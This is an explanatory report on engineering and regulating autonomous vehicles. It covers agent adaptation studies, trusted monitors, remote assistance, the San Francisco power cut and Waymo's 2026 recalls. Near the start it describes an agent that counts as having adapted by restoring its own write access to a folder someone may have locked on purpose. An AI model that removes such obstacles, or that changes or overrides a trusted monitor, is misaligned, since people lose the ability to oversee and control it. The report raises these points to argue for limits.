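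Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 95% to 62%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89% to 74%. Telling the models what had changed recovered much of the loss. Models that adapted poorly often encountered evidence of the change but repeated the failed approach and gave up early. Training on changed tasks improved results on new ones.

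The researchers chose changes that would break a working solution, so these figures don't show how often such changes occur in ordinary use. Their measure of success also doesn't account for whether an agent may remove an obstacle. If a folder has become read-only, an agent can count as having adapted by restoring its own write access. But somebody may have locked the folder for a good reason, just as somebody may have put up the scaffolding to keep vehicles out. An adaptive system therefore needs a way to determine which obstacles it may remove.

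### Verifying a vehicle that changes itself

Adaptation can invalidate earlier verification, because proofs and tests apply to the vehicle as it was before the change. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic updates to a vehicle's critical software already break the rule that nobody may modify a certified product. Changes that the vehicle makes itself depart further from this rule, since no engineer sees them before they take effect. VLCP discards a new helper function if it fails to load, but a function that loads may still be unsafe.

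One reply is that unexpected events have often already invalidated the verification. Georgescu and colleagues point out that once an assumption fails, the old controller may do anything, so continuing unchanged isn't safe either. But this is as much a reason to stop as to adapt.

Engineers can also verify a set of operating modes in advance and let the vehicle choose only among those. They have to check the switches between modes too, because a vehicle that enters its frost mode at 2 m/s needs time to slow to that mode's limit of 1 m/s. Six modes have 30 possible switches. This approach gives the strongest assurance, but it can't cover a response that nobody prepared.

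For other changes, the vehicle can repeat part of the verification before it moves. Suppose a package is too large for the vehicle's deck, so the vehicle plans to tow it on a trailer that has no brakes and weighs a third as much as the vehicle. The main brakes would then decelerate the vehicle at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.6. To stop in time from 2 m/s, the vehicle would need to see a person walking towards it when they are still 5.9 metres away, but its cameras are guaranteed to detect people only within 5 metres, so the plan fails the check at that speed. The vehicle can almost instantly solve the same formula for speed, which gives a limit of about 1.7 m/s. It doesn't have to recheck the cameras, because the trailer doesn't affect them. But the formula covers only stopping, so this check would miss the risk that the trailer might tip over in a bend.

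Finally, the team can prevent any adaptation from changing or overriding the trusted monitor and brake, including code that a language model has just written. This is probably the best protection against bad plans, but it depends on the monitor's assumptions being correct. For a vehicle moving at 1.7 m/s on a wet floor, the monitor uses a stopping distance of 3.4 metres. With the trailer attached, the vehicle needs 4.4 metres, so the monitor would intervene a metre too late. The vehicle must therefore update the monitor's braking figure through a separately verified procedure before towing, or the team must forbid towing.

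## Getting help from people and other systems

When none of its own plans passes the necessary checks, the delivery vehicle can ask someone for help. Its rules already include "call the supervisor", but the team still has to decide how that call works. Marron and colleagues list questions for designers to answer, such as whether the helper should be a person or a machine, nearby or remote. For the delivery vehicle, the answers might look like this:

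| Decision | Choice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | After three minutes without progress | Constant calls make the supervisor careless |
| Whom to ask | A nearby worker for simple jobs, otherwise the supervisor | The nearest person is a visitor |
| What to send | Camera views, a map and the reason for the call | The cameras don't show the object that matters |
| What the helper may command | Choose a route, identify an object, cancel the trip | The helper approves something dangerous |
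| What to do meanwhile | Stand still, or wait in a bay if on the fire route | The wait lasts longer than planned |

The first decision depends on how long an answer takes. Suppose a wrong guess about soft ground would leave the vehicle stuck for 100 minutes, and the supervisor usually replies correctly within 5. Asking saves time if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. If the supervisor is busy and a reply takes 50 minutes, asking saves time only above 50%. (This comparison doesn't apply to guesses that could injure someone.)

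Companies differ in how much control they give remote helpers. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives advice or revised goals, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants respond to requests from the car, which can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. Tesla's helpers can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which is based on answers from seven companies.

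Delays matter much more when a person drives a car remotely than when they answer its requests for information. Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds each way for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. With the longer delay, a car moving at 10 miles per hour would travel 2.2 metres between recording an image and receiving a command based on it, plus the distance it covers while the helper reacts. The same half-second delay hardly matters when a helper is telling a stationary car whether a traffic light is working.

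### Help the vehicle did not ask for

A vehicle can't request help with a problem it hasn't detected. Marron and colleagues therefore want passers-by to be able to warn a vehicle of danger, and a control centre to be able to override it or stop it completely. They also suggest displaying the vehicle's identity, on a printed sticker if necessary, so that someone who finds it stuck without a radio signal can notify its owner.

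The team has to decide whose instructions the vehicle should follow. A reasonable rule is that anyone may stop it but only a few people may make it move. The delivery vehicle could have a red button that cuts power to the motor without relying on the driving agent, and a key to restart it. It could also stop when anyone shouts or raises a hand, but need the supervisor's approval before following an instruction to drive past a barrier. On a public road, a car also has to obey a police officer who waves it through a red light, so it has to distinguish the officer from somebody in a similar jacket.

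People can abuse an easy way of stopping a vehicle. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). A stopped vehicle can also block firefighters, so the delivery vehicle needs a brake release that lets them push it aside.

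### Announcing intentions, copying and negotiating

Some help comes from ordinary interactions with other road users. Marron and colleagues suggest that a car could signal from far away that it will stop at a crossing, so that pedestrians can start walking sooner. But pedestrians may rely on the signal before the car has slowed down, or think the whole road is safe when a car in the next lane hasn't stopped. Displaying "stopping" is therefore safer than displaying "cross now", and the car should not change its plan after announcing it.

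A vehicle can also copy other vehicles. If a car's own lane is empty and the next one is full of queuing cars, Marron and colleagues think it should probably join the queue, because something is presumably blocking the empty lane. But other drivers may be wrong, or their vehicles may have different abilities. For example, a forklift with high ground clearance can cross a puddle that would stop a delivery vehicle.

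Copying also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a lane is equally likely to be open or blocked, and each driver judges this correctly 80% of the time. If three drivers decide independently and all avoid the lane, the probability that it is blocked is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If the second and third drivers copied the first, the probability is only 80%.

Negotiation helps when a constraint is flexible. Marron and colleagues give the example of people in a queue who let someone in a hurry go first. If the delivery vehicle meets a forklift in a narrow lane, it could offer to reverse because its own package isn't urgent. But if urgency always wins, any machine can get priority by claiming it, so the factory might limit each machine to two urgent claims a day. The team also has to specify that the vehicle may accept a five-minute delay but may never give up its safe distance from people.

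### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help once per hour of driving, and each request takes 90 seconds. That makes 90,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep 25 helpers busy on average. The company needs a few more, because requests arrive irregularly. With 30 helpers, a standard queueing formula predicts that about a quarter of the requests have to wait, and that the average wait over all requests is 4.5 seconds.

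As long as the requests are independent, the number of helpers needed at any moment varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, so 40 helpers would almost always be enough. But if a power cut or a snowstorm raises the rate to 20 requests per vehicle per hour, the same calculation gives 500 helpers.

If the company still has only 30 people answering requests, they can complete 1,200 an hour. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because waiting vehicles don't send new requests. By then, about 60 vehicles would be driving, 30 would be getting help and 910 would be waiting. The average wait would be 45 minutes. Few companies would pay 500 people to be ready for a rare event, so it is better to let one answer cover many vehicles or to take vehicles off the road before the queue forms.

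In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took 90 seconds, they could answer 2,800 an hour, slightly less than one per car. Waymo says it can add staff when demand rises. But all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't check whether the staffing is adequate.

### The San Francisco power cut

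On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the event in detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, after first treating the number of stopped cars as confidential.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. During one power outage, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose far above the usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began withdrawing its cars faster. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

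Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

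The few blocked roads still caused serious harm. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move, and that count doesn't include delays.

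Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. The requests may have made individual crossings safer, but together they produced a backlog that blocked streets. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Signals had been dark for five hours before the backlog formed, which supports his view. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's filing doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether they contributed.

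The order in which helpers answer requests can matter too. In a post for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The second car in such a line can't move until someone clears the first, so the help desk has to treat the cars as a group.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there need to ask for help less often or, according to a company official in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, not at all. Reducing requests deals with the cause better than adding a few helpers would. But after an earthquake, cars might ask about rubble or cracked roads, which neither change covers. A mistake in marking a region would also affect every car there. Waymo told the city that it had improved its ability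 to add staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers.

### Why people who rarely intervene do it badly

Help may be poor even when there are enough helpers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator must then watch a machine that almost never fails and take over when it does.

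Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who hasn't been controlling the plant doesn't know its current state well enough to act quickly. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. The most reliable automation may therefore require the most operator training.

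Remote assistance avoids part of this problem. Waymo's helpers respond to requests instead of monitoring cars continuously, so they don't have to stay alert in front of a quiet screen. They still have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, and if nearly every request deserves a "yes", they may start approving them without looking carefully. Once the delivery vehicle probes obstacles itself, its supervisor will get only about 20 calls a year and will need regular drills, including some where the right answer is "no".

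Companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. However, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This incident shows that the car's own check can fail, though not how often. A car is least able to recognise bad advice when it can't judge the situation, which is also when it asks for help.

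### Rules for remote staff and emergency responders

Senator Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, and he has asked NHTSA to investigate. California adopted detailed rules in April 2026. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, which may be foreign. They must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from emergency responders. Companies must also describe in their safety case what triggers a request for help, how long answers take, what data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum delays.

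California's emergency provisions for autonomous vehicles took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both by telephone and through a voice link at the car. Officials can also close an area to autonomous vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also give emergency workers access to manual override systems.

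If someone had answered within 30 seconds, the dispatcher would not have spent 53 minutes on hold. But San Francisco's fire department told the city that the person who answers is sometimes unable to move the car.

California now also requires companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane and whether several of their cars did so at once. A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so one that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove on by itself would not count. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would meet this definition.

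## Judging readiness and learning from operation

Regulators can learn from such reports what went wrong on the road, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether a vehicle is ready to drive there. The delivery vehicle's team now has proofs, test results, monitors, a fallback and a supervisor to call. Engineers assemble all this in a safety case to judge whether it is enough.

### How a safety case works

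A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the vehicle is acceptably safe for deliveries in this yard. The team splits this into smaller claims until a proof, a test report or an inspection can support each one, and argues that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Many teams draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of entry. One project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, combined this notation with bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other.

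The people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, which can ruin the case. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

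Teams can guard against this by writing doubts into the case, next to the relevant claims. A doubt stays open until somebody answers it with evidence or a named manager accepts the risk. A reviewer challenging the delivery vehicle's case could look for an object that the vehicle hits. She could also accept a test result but deny that it supports the claim, perhaps because the team tested only with objects from its own office. Or she could show that the test used last year's software.

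### One branch for the delivery vehicle

The claim that the vehicle handles unexpected obstacles acceptably needs a numerical limit. For example, the factory might agree to at most one collision with an unfamiliar obstacle every two years, counting a fall into a pit as a collision.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt still open |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras' software notices when it does not understand an object | Trials with 60 unfamiliar objects, of which it flagged 57 | The team chose the objects |
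| If the driving agent carries on anyway, the trusted brake stops the vehicle in time | Proof of the switching distance; brake tests on a wet floor; the run-time monitor | The laser scanner sees only what is at knee height |
| Once stopped, the vehicle does not make things worse | Model check of the rules; drills with the supervisor | The model contains one object and one worker |
| The vehicle detects pits and hanging objects, which the scanner misses | Only the camera trials above | Nobody has tested the cameras on pits |

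The vehicle meets about 50 unfamiliar objects a year. If the software misses 5% of them and the scanner misses 10%, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 0.25 objects a year. That is one collision every four years, which meets the target.

But the cameras may also have trouble detecting a pit in dark ground. In the worst case, the scanner misses every object that the cameras miss, and the vehicle has 2.5 collisions a year. The cameras' miss rate is also uncertain. With three misses in 60 trials, the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, and then even independent misses would produce 0.6 collisions a year. The entry for this branch is therefore "not yet supported". The team could test the cameras on pits, add a scanner that points at the ground, or have someone check the yard for open pits every morning.

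### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that sets out what a safety case has to cover when no human driver is there to help. The developer must address each topic in its long lists or explain why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard doesn't prescribe sensors, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so it can be used for vehicles that nobody has designed yet. But developers set their own acceptance criteria, so two vehicles could both conform and still differ a lot in safety.

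The standard also requires developers to keep checking the case after release. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to one claim, with a threshold at which the claim counts as false. Crash counts can serve as indicators, but many useful ones don't involve harm. For example, the delivery vehicle's stopping distance depends on the claim that nobody in the yard approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second. If the cameras track a jogger moving at 3 metres per second on the far side of the yard, the claim is false and the team has to reopen that part of the case, even though she is in no danger.

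For rare events, the team has to choose the threshold carefully. If the true rate is one collision every two years, the chance of two or more in a given year is 9%, and of three or more about 1%. If the true rate is 2.5 a year, the chance of at least two is 71%. Two is a sensible threshold here, since a false alarm only leads to a review.

An indicator can test only a claim that someone has written down. Indicators that respond to many causes, such as bumper contact or a rescue by a worker, partly make up for this limitation.

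### Who approves an automated vehicle

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard unless a law or contract requires it. The delivery vehicle stays on private land, where machinery and workplace safety law apply. The rules for road vehicles vary by jurisdiction.

| Place | Before the vehicle drives | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal standards; nobody approves the driving software | NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls |
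| California | The DMV issues permits for testing and for deployment | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| European Union | A national authority approves the vehicle type under Regulation 2022/1426, after examining the design, the manufacturer's safety management and tests | The manufacturer reports safety-relevant events |
| United Kingdom | Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles; its target for the full scheme is late 2027 | The Act provides for investigators and penalties |
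| UN | Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways, at up to 130 km/h since 2023; countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | The manufacturer monitors vehicles in use |

The UK Act aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than matching the average driver. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the draft of a much broader regulation centred on a safety case.

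The American federal system focuses mainly on what happens after an event. A company can repair a fault quickly because it can update every car before it files any papers. But part of the evidence on whether the repair works then comes from driving the updated cars on public roads.

California has tightened its regulation of self-driving cars. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules the DMV adopted on 28 April let it restrict one kind of operation without suspending a company's whole permit, and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

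### From an event to a repair

After an unexpected event, a team can go through six steps:

1. Record what the sensors registered and what the software concluded, before new data overwrites it.
2. Classify the event by the claim that failed and by the worst harm it could have caused.
3. Limit operation so that the event can't easily recur.
4. Fix the cause.
5. Check the fix on the original event, on similar ones and on all the old tests.
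6. Release the fix to a few vehicles first, and keep watching the indicator for the failed claim.

The fifth step takes time. If a fault used to appear about every two weeks, then by the rule of three, the team needs six weeks of similar driving without it to claim, at 95% confidence, that it has become rarer. Simulation and staged tests can shorten the wait if they reproduce the original fault with the old software.

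The second step largely decides whether the team repairs one case or its whole class. Suppose a worker closes a lane with striped tape at chest height, and the delivery vehicle drives through it. The developers could repair that one case by adding pictures of striped tape to the training data. Mounting a second scanner at chest height would repair a class of cases, because the vehicle would also stop for a chain or a half-lowered gate. But it would still drive between two cones, because the fault also lies in the assumption that the vehicle may use any physically clear lane. The tape, the chain and the cones all break that assumption.

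The team can test whether its repair works only for the tape or also for other lane closures. Somebody who didn't work on the fix lists 20 other ways people close a lane, such as a bench, a chalk mark or a raised hand, and doesn't show the developers the list. If the vehicle respects the tape but ignores most of the others, the repair covers one case. If it passes all 20, and they are a fair sample of what happens in the yard, the team can claim at 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 14% of closures.

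### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Waymo went through this cycle more than once in 2026. The dates up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures |
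| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New freeway restrictions from 19 May; recall decided on 8 June |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven further incidents in closed freeway lanes, three of them on the last day | California's restriction on 11 November; second recall filed on 19 November |

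The first recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo said the 13 incidents happened because the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The repair after the April incidents dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. It may have worked for those, but in May the cars encountered cones. The June repair was much broader. In its 17 June filing to NHTSA, Waymo promised only unspecified "software improvements" and operational protocols. The amended version of 2 July describes better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them, and lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in one. Slowing down on suspicion addresses construction zones in general, because the car doesn't have to recognise the particular arrangement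 of cones. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

Eleven incidents followed in October and November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes this count from the new recall documents, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. These eleven incidents occurred over 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days up to 18 May. We can't compare the rates per freeway mile without the mileage for both periods, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet has grown since. Several cars also drove into closures on the same day, and if it was the same closure, those incidents are closer to one event than to several.

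The California DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol cars while they held back traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

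The class of situations has widened each time, from planned closures to construction zones to closed lanes. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 had closed a road where there was no construction, so even a perfect construction-zone detector would not have helped. But the three cars on U.S. 101 drove into the kind of place that the June software was meant to recognise. Waymo had chosen a reasonable class, but its repair didn't cover it. When Waymo filed the second recall, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

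Press reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers puts each at 4,488 vehicles, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, but that figure probably comes from the June filing, which gives the same number.

### Hand signals and school buses

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report to the regulator of what is probably the same collision, in Austin at 8 miles per hour, with damage but no reported injury.

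Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash and almost two weeks before it filed the recall. If the new software only stores an officer's signal for longer, it fixes just one case of a wider fault, which is that the car treated an instruction as cancelled when it could no longer detect the person who gave it. The delivery vehicle had the same fault when it deleted the bending worker from its model. A repair for the whole class of faults would keep an instruction or a person in the model until the car detects evidence that the instruction no longer applies or the person has left.

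Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 concerned a similar error. Some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA began its investigation after a media report about one car. In its opening letter, it asked how far the problem extended and whether there had been similar incidents, which are the right questions to ask about any single event. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, because cars were still passing stopped buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

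### The list of 2020

In *Autonomics*, Harel and colleagues accepted that existing technology could probably handle varied road layouts and traffic, but they listed other situations that engineers had not adequately addressed.

| Difficulty named in 2020 | Waymo recalls in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Police instructions, spoken or signalled | The hand-signal recall |
| Poorly marked temporary diversions | Two recalls for closed freeway lanes |
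| Emergencies that responders have not yet dealt with, such as flooding | The flooded-road recall |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists who weave through traffic | None of these recalls |
| A passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop | None of these recalls |

Three of the paper's five difficulties led to recalls six years later, so the list was a good guide to later problems. The match is loose for diversions, because the cars failed at freeway closures that had signs and cones, which made them easier to handle than the paper's example. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the zone had construction signs and lights and that the car sped up.

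The list is weaker evidence for a new foundation. Police signals and flooding were familiar problems in 2020, and an engineer who opposed autonomics could have written the same list. It also leaves out school buses and dark traffic lights. Recalls cover only failures, while Waymo's cars make over half a million trips a week and, according to the company's own studies, have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

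### What known practice could have prevented

A better test is whether a careful team using well-known methods would have prevented these events. Such a team probably would have prevented the hand-signal crash. One of the four standard questions in STPA is whether a command could end too soon, and an analyst who asked it about "stay stopped for the officer" would quickly think of a lorry blocking the view. The same question covers the school-bus events. In these cases, the evidence supports making better use of known practice.

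The freeway closures are harder to assign. Known practice helped, since narrower operating limits removed the danger quickly each time. It also offers a starting point for testing, because American highway authorities follow a federal manual with dozens of typical roadworks layouts, and a team could simulate every one. But real sites differ from the manual, for example when a lorry knocks over a cone or workers leave a gap for their own vehicles. No established measure shows when a team has tested enough of these variations. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, even though the company had 13 incidents to learn from, full control of its fleet and a strong reason to get the repair right. That supports the demand by Harel and colleagues for a way to measure coverage, though such a measure could also become part of an existing standard.

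*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* takes a position between the two when it calls for a step change in "understanding and applying verification techniques". The right balance between understanding and applying depends on what went wrong inside companies such as Waymo, which the public filings do little to explain. The recall form's field for the cause of the defect is blank in the 17 June and 2 July versions. Its description of the defect joins two explanations with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell in how many of the 13 incidents the car recognised the closure and drove in anyway.
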